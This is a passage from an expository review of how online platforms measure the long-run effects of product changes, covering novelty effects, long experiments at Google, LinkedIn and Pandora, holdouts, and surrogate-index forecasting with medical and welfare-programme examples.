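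YouTube runs a simpler test more than 10,000 times a day. It fits a straight line to the daily effects, and the slope is the estimated trend. The margin of error is hard to estimate because the errors on successive days are correlated. Haulk and colleagues ran 1,000 A/A tests of 14 days each, after adjusting for differences between the groups that existed beforehand. Ordinary 95% intervals for the slope contained the true value, zero, only 90% of the time, so they produced twice as many false trends as intended. Haulk and colleagues corrected the intervals with the jackknife, which repeats the calculation leaving out one large group of users at a time and measures how much the result varies. The corrected intervals contained zero 96% of the time. In simulations, the straight-line test also detected curved trends almost as often as a more complicated test designed for them.

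### The exponential model

Detecting a trend does not reveal where it will end. For an effect that builds up gradually, a common model is

effect(t) = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

where t is the number of days since exposure and k sets the speed. The effect starts at zero, rises fastest at first and levels off. The half-life is the time it takes to reach half of its final size, and it equals 0.693/k. A novelty effect needs a second term, because it starts at some size S and moves towards a final size F, so that effect(t) = F + (S − F)e^(−kt). For Pinterest's badges, S is 7% and F is 2.5%.

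Workshop participants reported that when a social network changes its content ranking, the effect on daily users has a half-life of around one month. With a 30-day half-life, k is 0.0231 per day. The share of the final effect that has appeared is 15% after 7 days, 28% after 14 days, 75% after two months and 95% only after about 130 days. A change that will eventually raise daily users by 1% has raised them by only 0.28% on day 14. A test that reports the average effect over its two weeks would show only about 0.15%, because the average includes the smaller effects of the early days. A team whose test can detect only changes of 0.5% or more would probably discard the idea.

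Dividing the day-14 effect by 0.28 gives a forecast of the final effect, but the forecast depends heavily on the assumed half-life of one month. If the day-14 effect is 0.28%, a half-life of two weeks implies a final effect of 0.56%, one month implies 1.0%, and two months implies 1.9%. The division also multiplies the standard error by the same factor as the estimate. The one-month figure is the participants' own report, with no published data to support it, and other products behave differently. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. With a one-month half-life, they would grow by only a third over that time, so if Pandora's effects followed this model, their half-life was at least two months.

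### Whether novelty changes decisions

Most workshop participants agreed that effects commonly change in size after the first few days but disagreed about how much this matters. One platform ignores the first few days of data in its tests. Other participants thought novelty would not usually change the decision.

Both views can be right, because the answer depends on the decision rule. A team that releases any change with a significant gain in daily users would have released Pinterest's badges whether the gain was 7% or 2.5%. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that experiments often show a gain in one important metric and a loss in another, so the size of each matters. Suppose a criterion gives 1 point for each 1% rise in clicks and 10 points for each 1% rise in sessions per user. A change that raises clicks by 3% and lowers sessions by 0.2% scores 3 − 2 = 1 and passes. If half of the extra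 clicks come from curiosity and fade, the lasting score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the team should have dropped the change.

Ignoring the first few days of a test removes novelty effects that fade within that time. On a site that people visit daily, this excludes few users, since most of them return later in the test. It doesn't help with effects that take weeks to fade or build up. Those require a longer test or a reliable estimate of the half-life from earlier tests.

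## Measuring long-run effects directly

The simplest way to find out what a change does after six months is to keep the test running for six months. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some single-feature tests for three months or more. If every user keeps the same version throughout, the difference between the groups in month six is the total effect on people who have used the new version for that long. This is usually the number the company wants, but it doesn't explain why the effect has changed since week two.

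Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang ran into this problem at Google when they studied "ads blindness", a gradual loss of willingness to click on ads. Suppose the control group clicks on 10.0% of the ads it sees, a group that sees extra ads clicks on 9.0%, and the gap is one point on both day 1 and day 60. Users may not have changed. Or better ads in the holiday season may have narrowed the immediate gap to 0.7 points, while 60 days of extra ads made users less willing to click, adding 0.3 points. A plain long test gives the same graph in both cases. Modelling could not separate the two, so Hohnhold and colleagues turned to better designs.

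### The post-period

In Google's first design, the same users stay in their groups through three stages. In the pre-period, both groups get the old version, so the team can check that they behave alike. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group gets the new version. In the post-period, both groups get the old version again. The groups now see the same product in the same season, so the immediate effect is zero. Any remaining difference comes from what users learned during the treatment period.

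Suppose that in the post-period the control group clicks on 10.0% of ads and the former treatment group on 9.7%. The treated users have learned to click 3% less. If the extra ads raised revenue by 5% before any learning, the long-run gain is about 1.9% (1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185). If the treated users had learned to click 6% less, revenue would fall by 1.3% (1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987). A two-week test would have shown a gain of nearly 5% in both cases.

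The team gets no result until the treatment ends, which Hohnhold and colleagues call "a real downer in practice". The design also misses any learning that shows only when people use the new version. For example, it can't measure how well people have learned to use a new button, because the button is gone in the post-period.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify gave users personalised podcast recommendations and kept tracking them after the test ended, from May to July 2019. The large effects on podcast listening shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. The researchers concluded that a short exposure to the recommendations did not change long-term listening. However, Spotify briefly removed the shelf of recommended podcasts from the app after the test, so for a while anyone who had formed a habit of using it could not.

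### The cookie-day comparison

Google's second design tracks learning during the treatment period. Google identified users by their cookies. In the main experiment, each cookie keeps the new version for months. In a parallel experiment, a program draws a fresh random set of cookies from a large pool every day, gives them the new version for that day and then returns them to the old one. Cookies in the pool almost always get the old version, so the ones drawn on day 60 belong to people with the habits of control users.

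On day 60, both groups see the new version under the same conditions, and the difference between them is the effect of 60 days of learning. Repeating the comparison every day gives a learning curve. The same data also give the immediate effect on each day, which is the difference between the one-day group and users on the old version. In the example above, the figures for day 60 might be:

| Group | Ads clicked | Difference |
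|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 10.0% | |
| New version for one day | 9.3% | −0.7 points (immediate effect) |
| New version for 60 days | 9.0% | −0.3 points (learned effect) |

The method needs a large pool of users. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used it in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, with login identifiers instead of cookies. They varied the minimum gap between two ads in the feed from 3 to 9, with 6 as the usual setting. About 1 million members stayed on each setting throughout. In a separate pool of about 50 million, members had a 0.42% chance of getting an altered setting and otherwise saw the usual one.

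Over the first three months, members who saw ads more often became less willing to click on them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Daily users' behavior settled quickly, while that of members who rarely visited was still changing. Yan and colleagues found a measurable long-term effect on the number of people who interacted with the feed, but none on the total number of interactions. They explain that very active members produce most of the interactions, while less active ones have more influence on the number of people. Most of the learned effects had not levelled off when they were reported, so their final size is unknown.

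The comparison works best when the new version doesn't seem novel to users who see it for a single day. Someone who sees a redesigned page for one day may click around out of curiosity. The analyst would then count those extra clicks as part of the immediate effect and mistake their decline in the main group for learning. An extra ad on a search page is unlikely to cause this problem.

Neither design covers everyone who might react. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that randomising users cannot capture how advertisers respond. If a company releases a denser ad layout to everyone, some advertisers may find their ads less effective and pay less per click, but a test on a small share of users would not show this.

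### Google's advertising results

Google's long-term studies usually lasted about three months. In one set of ten changes to the number or ranking of search ads, each group's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Exponential curves with the same rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the direction of these shifts in willingness to click to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to.

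Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing the formula that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to how satisfied users are after they click. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of search ads by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures. The cuts would have looked unprofitable in short tests, since extra ads bring in money at once and users only click less later.

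Hohnhold and colleagues argue that the learned effects are not an artifact of which cookies last for months, because ad quality predicts the size and direction of the effects and there is no reason it should predict such an artifact. Larger changes also produced larger effects. These are good arguments that ads blindness exists, but weaker support for the claim about the business, which also depends on advertisers.

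### The Pandora experiment

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment at Pandora, which plays audio ads to listeners who don't pay. The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included almost 35 million listeners. Pandora interrupted the music 3, 4 or 6 times an hour and played an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads each time. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% formed a control group with the usual four breaks an hour of 1.5 ads each. Pandora assigned new listeners in the same way as they joined, so the groups continued to resemble its audience.

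Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, so the groups' ad loads differed less than planned. The lowest group heard 2.7 ads an hour, the control group 3.6 and the highest group 5.0. In the final month, the lowest group listened for 1.8% more hours than the control group, and the highest for 2.9% fewer. Across all the groups, the relationship was close to linear, with each additional ad per hour reducing listening by 2.1%. Listeners mostly responded by starting fewer sessions or leaving altogether, and their listening time on the days they listened fell by only 0.4%.

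The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and by 0.07% by the end. Measured at the start, an extra ad per hour would have seemed to reduce Pandora's listening by about 0.6%, instead of about 2%. According to the version of the paper published in 2025, even a two-month test, which is long by the industry's standards, could have missed more than half of the effect at one year.

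*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the earlier experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. A test that is long enough to measure one outcome can therefore be too short for another.

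LinkedIn's learned effects were small compared with its immediate ones, while Pandora's effect tripled, probably in part because the two companies measured different outcomes. When a feed shows more ads, the share that people click on falls at once, so the immediate effect is large. A music listener has to notice the extra ads, become annoyed and find something else to listen to, which takes time. LinkedIn also reported its results after only three months.

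Pandora's result does not imply that the company should have played fewer ads. The group with the highest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour and listened for 2.9% fewer hours, so it heard roughly a third more ads in total. One more ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Their agreement with Pandora prevented Goli and colleagues from publishing a full comparison of costs and benefits.

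### How observational estimates compared

Many companies would analyse the data they already have rather than run a 21-month experiment. Goli and colleagues tested this approach on the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard different numbers of ads for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The table shows the estimated effect of one more ad per hour.

| Method | Hours listened | Days active |
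|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group and region | −11.5% | −8.9% |

Adjusting for more differences between listeners made the estimates worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour. Long listening reduces the number of ads per hour, but comparing listeners makes it look as if fewer ads cause long listening. The method based on advertisers' demand passed the usual statistical check for its strength but gave the least accurate estimates.

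Following the same listeners over 20 months helped with only one outcome. The estimate for active days was −2.4%, against −2.1% in the experiment for comparable listeners, but the estimate for hours was almost three times too large. In the experiment, more ads led to more paid subscriptions. The observational estimates suggested the opposite, which seemed plausible because annoyed listeners might think less of the whole service.

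### Holdouts

A holdout is a random group of users who stay on the old version for months after a company releases a change to everyone else, so the company still has a comparison. The group has to be small because its members miss any improvement and engineers have to maintain the old version for them.

A small holdout limits what the company can detect. Suppose a service with 100 million users holds back 1% of them, and 10% of its users subscribe. The standard error of the difference in subscription rate is about √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000,000), or 0.03 percentage points, because almost all of the error comes from the much smaller holdout. At 80% power, the smallest change the company can detect is 2.8 times as large, or 0.084 points, which is 0.84% of the subscription rate. Many worthwhile changes have smaller effects.

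Running a test longer gives little extra precision. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which uses tests from YouTube, splits the variance of an estimate into two parts. One part shrinks with every extra day, and the other persists for as long as the same users stay in the same groups. If half of a one-day test's variance is persistent, the standard error of a 90-day test is still √(0.5 + 0.5/90), or 71%, of the one-day test's. With new users every day, it would be 11%.

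Companies can get a larger effect to measure by withholding many changes from the same group. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of tests every day, withhold all the changes from a group of users to measure their cumulative effect. This kind of holdout is a good check on a company's claims about its own progress. If ten releases each showed a gain of 0.5% in their tests, the total should be about 5%. If the holdout shows 3%, some of the ten gains may have been due to chance, some effects may have faded, and some changes may have competed for the same users' time, but the holdout can't show which of these happened.

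Holdouts for a single feature can have a similar problem, because teams keep improving the feature. Suppose a company releases a new home page in January and revises it in March and June. In early July, the difference between the holdout and everyone else reflects two months of the first version, three months of the second and one month of the third. The company wants to know the effect of a year with the third version, but users have had it for only a month.

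Sigerson and colleagues express this by writing a user's outcome at time t as Yₜ(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ), where each Z is the version the user had in one period. The holdout estimates the effect of one whole sequence of versions compared with keeping the old version throughout. Recovering the effect of the final version or of one refinement is an open problem, though short tests of each refinement might help.

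The treatment can change even if engineers don't modify it. A recommender system retrains on its users' behavior, and it may use data from both groups. The old system then learns from the new system's users, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Engineers can train each system only on its own group's data, but each then learns from different data than it would after a full release.

The tests that companies run for a long time are also unusual. Teams tend to stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Published long-run results therefore include few plainly bad ideas.

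### Pitfalls of following people for months

These designs depend on tracking the same people. Dmitriev and colleagues (2016) discuss four problems with long tests: unstable cookies, survivorship, selection and trends that are not real.

When users clear their cookies, they can be reassigned to the other group, and this biases the results more the longer the test runs. Suppose 20% of users clear their cookies each month and each then has an even chance of landing in either group. After three months, only 51% still have their original cookie (0.8³), and about a quarter of the treatment group started in the control group. The test still measures the immediate effect correctly, because everyone in the treatment group sees the new version. But it underestimates the learned effect, because each group now includes users who spent part of the test in the other. Microsoft uses cookie identifiers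 only for short experiments. LinkedIn and Pandora avoided much of the problem by using account identifiers.

Survivorship bias arises when a change drives some people away and the analyst studies only those who remain. Suppose each group has 500 keen listeners, who listen for 20 hours a month, and 500 casual ones, who listen for 10. Extra ads in one group drive away 100 of its casual listeners. The average among the remaining listeners rises from 15 hours to 15.6, although total listening falls by 6.7%. Goli and colleagues avoided this bias by including everyone who had used the free service during the experiment and counting zero hours for those who had left. About 40% of the loss in listening, which an analysis of active listeners would have missed, came from people who did not listen at all in the final month.

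Selection bias is a mismatch between the people in the analysis and the people who will receive the change. If an analyst handles unstable cookies by keeping only those that last the whole test, the sample consists of people who rarely clear their cookies. The treatment and control groups may still be comparable, but the result may not apply to anyone else. Heavy users are also more likely to enter a test, and someone who stays away during the enrolment period never enters it. At LinkedIn, a test dominated by daily users would have suggested that the effect of ads settles within weeks, because the slow changes occurred among occasional visitors.

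Finally, a trend in the measured effect may not come from a change in users. Early cumulative readings can drift by chance, and the treatment can vary in strength over a long test. At Pandora, advertisers bought more ads in December than in January, so the difference in ads between the highest group and the control group was larger in December. If the listening gap widened in December and narrowed in January, an analyst could easily mistake the change in ads for listeners becoming annoyed and then recovering. Google's cookie-day comparison removes this false trend, because the one-day group gets the same December ads as the group that has had the new version for months.

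## When a short-term measure can stand in for a later outcome

A company cannot run a 21-month experiment on every change, so it has to infer most long-run effects from short-term measures. Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier, because a trial that counts deaths can take years. They worked out formal conditions under which a quicker measurement gives the right answer.

### The CAST trial and Prentice's criterion

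Heart attack survivors who have many extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than those who have few. In the 1980s, doctors therefore gave many of them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. After confirming that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, the researchers randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to take the drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) report in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

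The drugs had improved the surrogate in every patient who entered the trial, but they more than doubled the death rate. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The drugs apparently suppressed the milder heartbeat disturbances that doctors counted while making fatal ones more likely.

In 1989, the year in which the researchers stopped both drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment and those who did not must have the same distribution of outcomes. Let W be 1 for treatment and 0 for control, S the surrogate, Y the later outcome, and X whatever researchers knew about each person beforehand. The criterion is then

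W ⊥ Y | S, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among people with the same values of". In CAST, this would have required patients with equally few extra beats to face the same risk of death with or without the drug. An association between the surrogate and the outcome is much weaker evidence. Extra beats really did go with a higher risk of death, which is why doctors had trusted them.

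### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to cases with several short-term measures. The method combines two data sets. The experimental sample includes each user's group and short-term measures, but not the long-term outcome, which hasn't happened yet. The historical sample includes users' short-term measures and long-term outcomes, but has no record of the treatment.

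The analyst uses the historical sample to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome. The prediction for a user with short-term measures s and background x is the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = average of Y among historical users with S = s and X = x

The analyst then computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

forecast effect = mean index in the treatment group − mean index in the control group

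Suppose a video service wants to know how a change will affect the number of days people watch in month six. In last year's records, each extra day of viewing in a user's first two weeks was associated with 0.6 more days in month six, and each extra show finished with 0.2 more. A two-week test raises viewing by 0.10 days and shows finished by 0.05. The forecast is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.07 more days in month six. These weights come from how each measure predicted the outcome in the past, whereas people choose the weights in an overall evaluation criterion, which is often also a weighted sum, by judgement.

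The forecast is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the experiment assigns users at random, so that the difference in short-term measures is an effect of the change. An A/B test normally meets this assumption by design, although a bug that loses users from one group can break it.

The surrogacy assumption is Prentice's criterion applied to all the short-term measures together. It requires that the change affect the outcome only through those measures. This may not hold for smaller school classes, which could raise pupils' later earnings by building social skills that test scores do not capture.

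Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an ad as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks predict purchases well if past ads were informative, but a clickbait ad raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site would probably reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking leave quickly.

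A hidden trait can also break surrogacy, even if the change affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose two users each watch ten hours during a test. The control user watches that much because she has plenty of free time. The treated user has less free time and reached ten hours only because a new feature drew him in. She will probably watch more than he does in month six, so the group still predicts the outcome among users with identical viewing. Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants from media platforms doubted whether anyone could ever remove this kind of confounding between short-term and long-term engagement. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) describes a way to partly correct for such traits by assuming a sequence among several short-term outcomes.

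Comparability requires the link between the short-term measures and the outcome to be the same in the historical sample as in the experiment. The link can differ because the product has changed since the historical data were collected, because the test attracts different people, or because a team has inflated the measure, as with the notifications sent every seven days. The historical sample must also include users like those in the experiment. If no past user watched 60 hours in two weeks, there is no record of what such users do later.

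The two samples cannot reveal whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because neither sample contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues do derive how large the errors would be. If only surrogacy fails, then

truth − forecast = average of [remaining effect × r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p))]

The remaining effect is the difference in outcome between treated and control users who have the same surrogate values. If the treatment moves the surrogates so much that nearly all users with the same surrogate values are in the same group, the forecast's error is small. But most online changes move the surrogates only slightly. The share of treated users is then about the same at all surrogate values as in the whole experiment, and the forecast misses almost all of the remaining effect.

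When comparability fails, the forecast error can shrink along with the change in the surrogate. Suppose a one-point increase in the surrogate corresponded to a 0.5 increase in the long-term outcome in the historical data, but corresponds to only 0.4 in the experiment. If the change being tested adds 2 points to the surrogate, the forecast is 1.0 and the true effect is 0.8. If it adds 0.02 points, the forecast is 0.010 and the true effect is 0.008. Both forecasts are 25% too high but have the right sign. An effect that bypasses the surrogate does not shrink with the surrogate's movement, so it can easily outweigh the forecast when the surrogate barely moves.

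### The GAIN experiment

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. Over that time the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, and average quarterly earnings by $249.

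Athey and colleagues then hid Riverside's long-run outcomes and tried to forecast them. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. They estimated how these surrogates relate to the nine-year outcome using data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. The table compares the employment forecasts with the autosurrogate, the simple average effect up to each point.

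| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters the simple average was almost twice the nine-year effect. The index was already close to that effect because it used historical data on how quickly early jobs tend to be lost. Its earnings estimate was also close, at $239 against a measured $249. The standard error of the employment forecast was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year measurement, because the index leaves out the part of people's later employment that the surrogates do not predict. That precision depends on the assumptions, and without surrogacy the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

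Because the researchers had all the data, they could check the assumptions directly by comparing treated and control people in Riverside who had the same surrogate values. With surrogates from only one quarter, the treated people's later employment was 5.2 points higher, so the surrogacy assumption failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

Comparability did fail the corresponding check. With six quarters of surrogates, employment over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early history, a statistically significant difference. The forecast was accurate anyway, probably because this gap affects the treatment and control groups equally and so cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A difference between the sites in how strongly early employment predicts later employment would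 not cancel out, and this check does not test for one.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme whose historical sample consisted of similar people in the same state and period. The nine-year average also includes the six quarters used as surrogates, which make up a sixth of it. And the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. A team that stopped after two quarters would have forecast 3.3 points, about half the actual effect. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared surrogate forecasts with long-run results for nine long trials in development economics and found that the forecasts tended to be too low.

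### The surrogate paradox

A forecast with the wrong sign will lead to the wrong decision, whereas one that is half the true effect may still lead to the right one. In the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several of the formal definitions. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, proved that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions: the treatment harms the outcome by a route outside the surrogate, something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment raises the surrogate for people other than those who benefit from a higher one.

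A surrogate fails most simply when the treatment also affects the later outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose a news app sends more notifications, which adds 2 visits per reader during the test. In past data, each extra visit was associated with a subscription 0.5 months longer, so the forecast is a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1 month. But the notifications also annoy readers, which shortens the average subscription by 1.5 months. The true effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 months.

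A second surrogate could prevent this mistake. If the notifications lead an extra 30% of readers to switch off all alerts, and readers who do so leave 5 months sooner, the index would include −0.3 × 5 = −1.5 months and give the correct total. But the team has to think of measuring the annoyance first, and past data must include enough annoyed readers to estimate how much sooner they leave.

When a hidden influence affects both the surrogate and the later outcome, the estimated value of the surrogate is wrong. Keen readers visit often and rarely cancel, so frequent visits go with long subscriptions even if visiting does nothing to keep people subscribed. Suppose an extra visit shortens a subscription by 0.1 months, because readers run out of interesting articles sooner. In the app's records, each extra visit still goes with 0.5 more months of subscription, so the forecast for 2 extra visits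 is again +1 month, when the true effect is −0.2 months.

The paradox can also occur when the treatment affects every user's long-term outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose a streaming service redesigns its home page to promote popular shows. The 80% of subscribers with mainstream tastes watch 1 hour more, and each extra hour lengthens their subscriptions by only 0.1 months, since they would mostly have stayed anyway. The other 20%, who came for unusual films, watch 1 hour less, and each lost hour shortens their subscriptions by 1 month. Average viewing rises by 0.6 hours, but the average subscription shortens by 0.12 months.

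| | Share of users | Change in viewing | Value of each hour | Contribution to viewing | Contribution to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream tastes | 80% | +1 hour | 0.1 months | +0.8 | +0.08 |
| Unusual tastes | 20% | −1 hour | 1 month | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| All users | 100% | | | +0.6 hours | −0.12 months |

Average viewing rises by 0.6 hours, and the average subscription shortens by 0.12 months. If both kinds of subscriber had the same average and spread of viewing in the past, each extra hour of viewing in the records would go with 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 more months of subscription. The forecast would be a gain of 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17 months.

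The service can avoid this error if it can tell the two kinds of subscriber apart before the test, for example from their viewing history. It would then estimate the value of an hour separately for each kind, and the index would give −0.12. This is why Prentice's criterion in its general form includes the background information X. Without X, viewing fails the criterion, because the subscribers who watch a given amount are a different mix of people in each group. Unrecorded differences are harder to protect against, because a test reveals the average change in viewing for each group of subscribers, not the change for each person.

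Such reversals may be uncommon in ordinary product tests, since Sigerson and colleagues cite a Netflix study in which decisions based on two-week and two-month results agreed in 95% of 200 tests. But the arithmetic shows that a reversal can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

### Why a permanent change breaks surrogacy

The GAIN programme helped people for a limited time, but a new ranking algorithm or home page stays in the product and keeps influencing users after the test ends. Measurements from the first two weeks cannot reflect influence that has not yet happened. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, conclude that surrogacy cannot reasonably hold for such changes unless the measurement itself lasts a long time.

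Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, express the difference with two quantities. Write Y(1, 1) for the outcome of users who have the change during the test and afterwards, Y(1, 0) for users who have it only during the test, and Y(0, 0) for users who never have it. Then

what the company wants = average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

what the surrogate index estimates = average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

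The index estimates only the effects that carry over from the test period, because it relies on the later behaviour of historical users, who did not have the change.

A surrogate index can greatly underestimate the long-term effect of a feature that stays in place after the test. Suppose a music service adds a feature that directly raises listening by 1 hour in every month it is available, and half of any increase carries over into the next month as habit. The effect is 1 hour in the first month, 1.5 in the second (0.5 × 1 + 1) and 1.75 in the third, and it reaches 1.97 by the sixth. A one-month test finds an effect of 1 hour. In historical data, half of any increase survives each month, so the surrogate index forecasts 1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.03 hours, for month six. That forecast would be right if the service removed the feature after the test. The autosurrogate, which assumes that the first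 month's effect will last, forecasts 1 hour, which is much closer but still only about half the true effect.

### Forecasting the effect of a permanent change

Two months of data from the music test would allow a better forecast. The effect rose from 1 hour to 1.5 hours, so if the analyst knows that half of the first month's gain carries over, the feature must be adding another hour each month. Halving the effect and adding an hour for each of the next four months gives 1.97 hours in month six. Tran and colleagues generalize this reasoning. They describe each user by a state, such as how long the user has subscribed and how much they watch. From the experiment, they learn how the state changes from one period to the next under each version, then project those changes forward.

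The calculation uses a tool from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of actions and rewards. The long-run value of a user in state s who always has version a is

q(s, a) = average outcome this period + γ × average q(next state, a)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. The forecast effect is proportional to the average difference between q under the new version and q under the old one. Nobody needs historical data on long-run outcomes. In place of surrogacy, the method requires that the next state depend only on the current state and version, and that the rules of change stay the same after the test. The music example would break this last condition if listeners grew tired of the feature in month four.

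Tran and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. In a simulated streaming service, it used two periods of data to track the true effect of treatments lasting from 1 to 120 periods. The surrogate index gave the same forecast for every duration because it counted only one period of treatment. But when the researchers hid a variable that drove users' states, their method severely understated the effect. This is a serious limitation because a real company never records everything that influences its users.

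A short test may also lack the relevant users. Van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* that random assignment makes the two groups comparable but does not ensure that the test includes the states that continued use will produce. If a recommendation system gradually turns casual viewers into people who watch every evening, a two-week test may contain very few who have already changed, and forecasts that rely on them become unstable. They address this by restricting the shape of the function q, so that common states provide information about rare ones. If the restriction is wrong, the method estimates the closest approximation the restriction allows, which may differ from the true effect.

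Huang and colleagues tried a related method on real data. Their model predicts next week's short-term measures from this week's, separately for each version of the product, then uses those predictions to predict the following week's, and so on. They used two long experiments on WeChat's search function, the only long tests of a single change available there during their study. The first gave 667,206 users shortcuts to recently used apps in their search history, with 665,830 users as controls, and measured how many days per week people searched.

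From only the first two weeks of data, the model forecast an effect of 1.347 for week seven, on a scale that WeChat altered for privacy. The measured effect was 1.278, so the forecast was about 5% too high. The model's average error over the remaining weeks was 0.087, compared with 0.479 for the common practice of assuming that the early effect will last. Across both experiments, the model's bias was 59.8% lower than that of the common practice.

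The gain was less clear in mean squared error, which penalises both bias and noise. In the first experiment, the model's error was slightly lower than that of simple extrapolation with two weeks of data (0.327 against 0.342), but higher with three weeks (0.324 against 0.263) and four weeks (0.314 against 0.243). Feeding predictions back into a model compounds their errors, so a less biased method can still give a less accurate estimate in a single test.

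Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, estimate how much business Uber would lose if late food deliveries became permanently more common, without needing to observe users' states. Uber does not want to delay orders on purpose for a year, but some orders already run late for reasons that have little to do with the customer. The researchers assume that lateness is as good as random among orders with the same observed features, such as time of day and basket size. They then compare what customers do in the weeks after a late order and after a punctual one.

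If one late delivery reduces a customer's future orders by 0.3 on average, and customers order four times a month, then raising the share of late deliveries by one percentage point adds 0.04 late deliveries per customer per month and loses 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 orders. The calculation does not require measuring customers' mood or loyalty, because late deliveries happen to loyal and disloyal customers alike. It is valid only for small changes. In the researchers' simulated market, a customer who has just had one late order responds differently to another, so the effect of a large rise in delays cannot be found by scaling up the effect of a small one. The method recovered the right answers in that simulation, which made lateness random, but Uber has not published its own results. The method suits events that come and go, such as delays or crashes, better than a redesign that everyone sees every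 day.

Another approach is to learn directly from earlier long experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026, *Many Hands Make Light Work*) used the first 20 days of 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, to predict the effects on day 55. If surrogacy and comparability held and the links were linear, early treatment effects would predict later effects in the same way that early outcome levels predict later levels. The two relationships differed significantly (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). This is direct evidence from a large platform that the way customers' ordering usually changes over time is a poor guide to how a treatment's effect changes.

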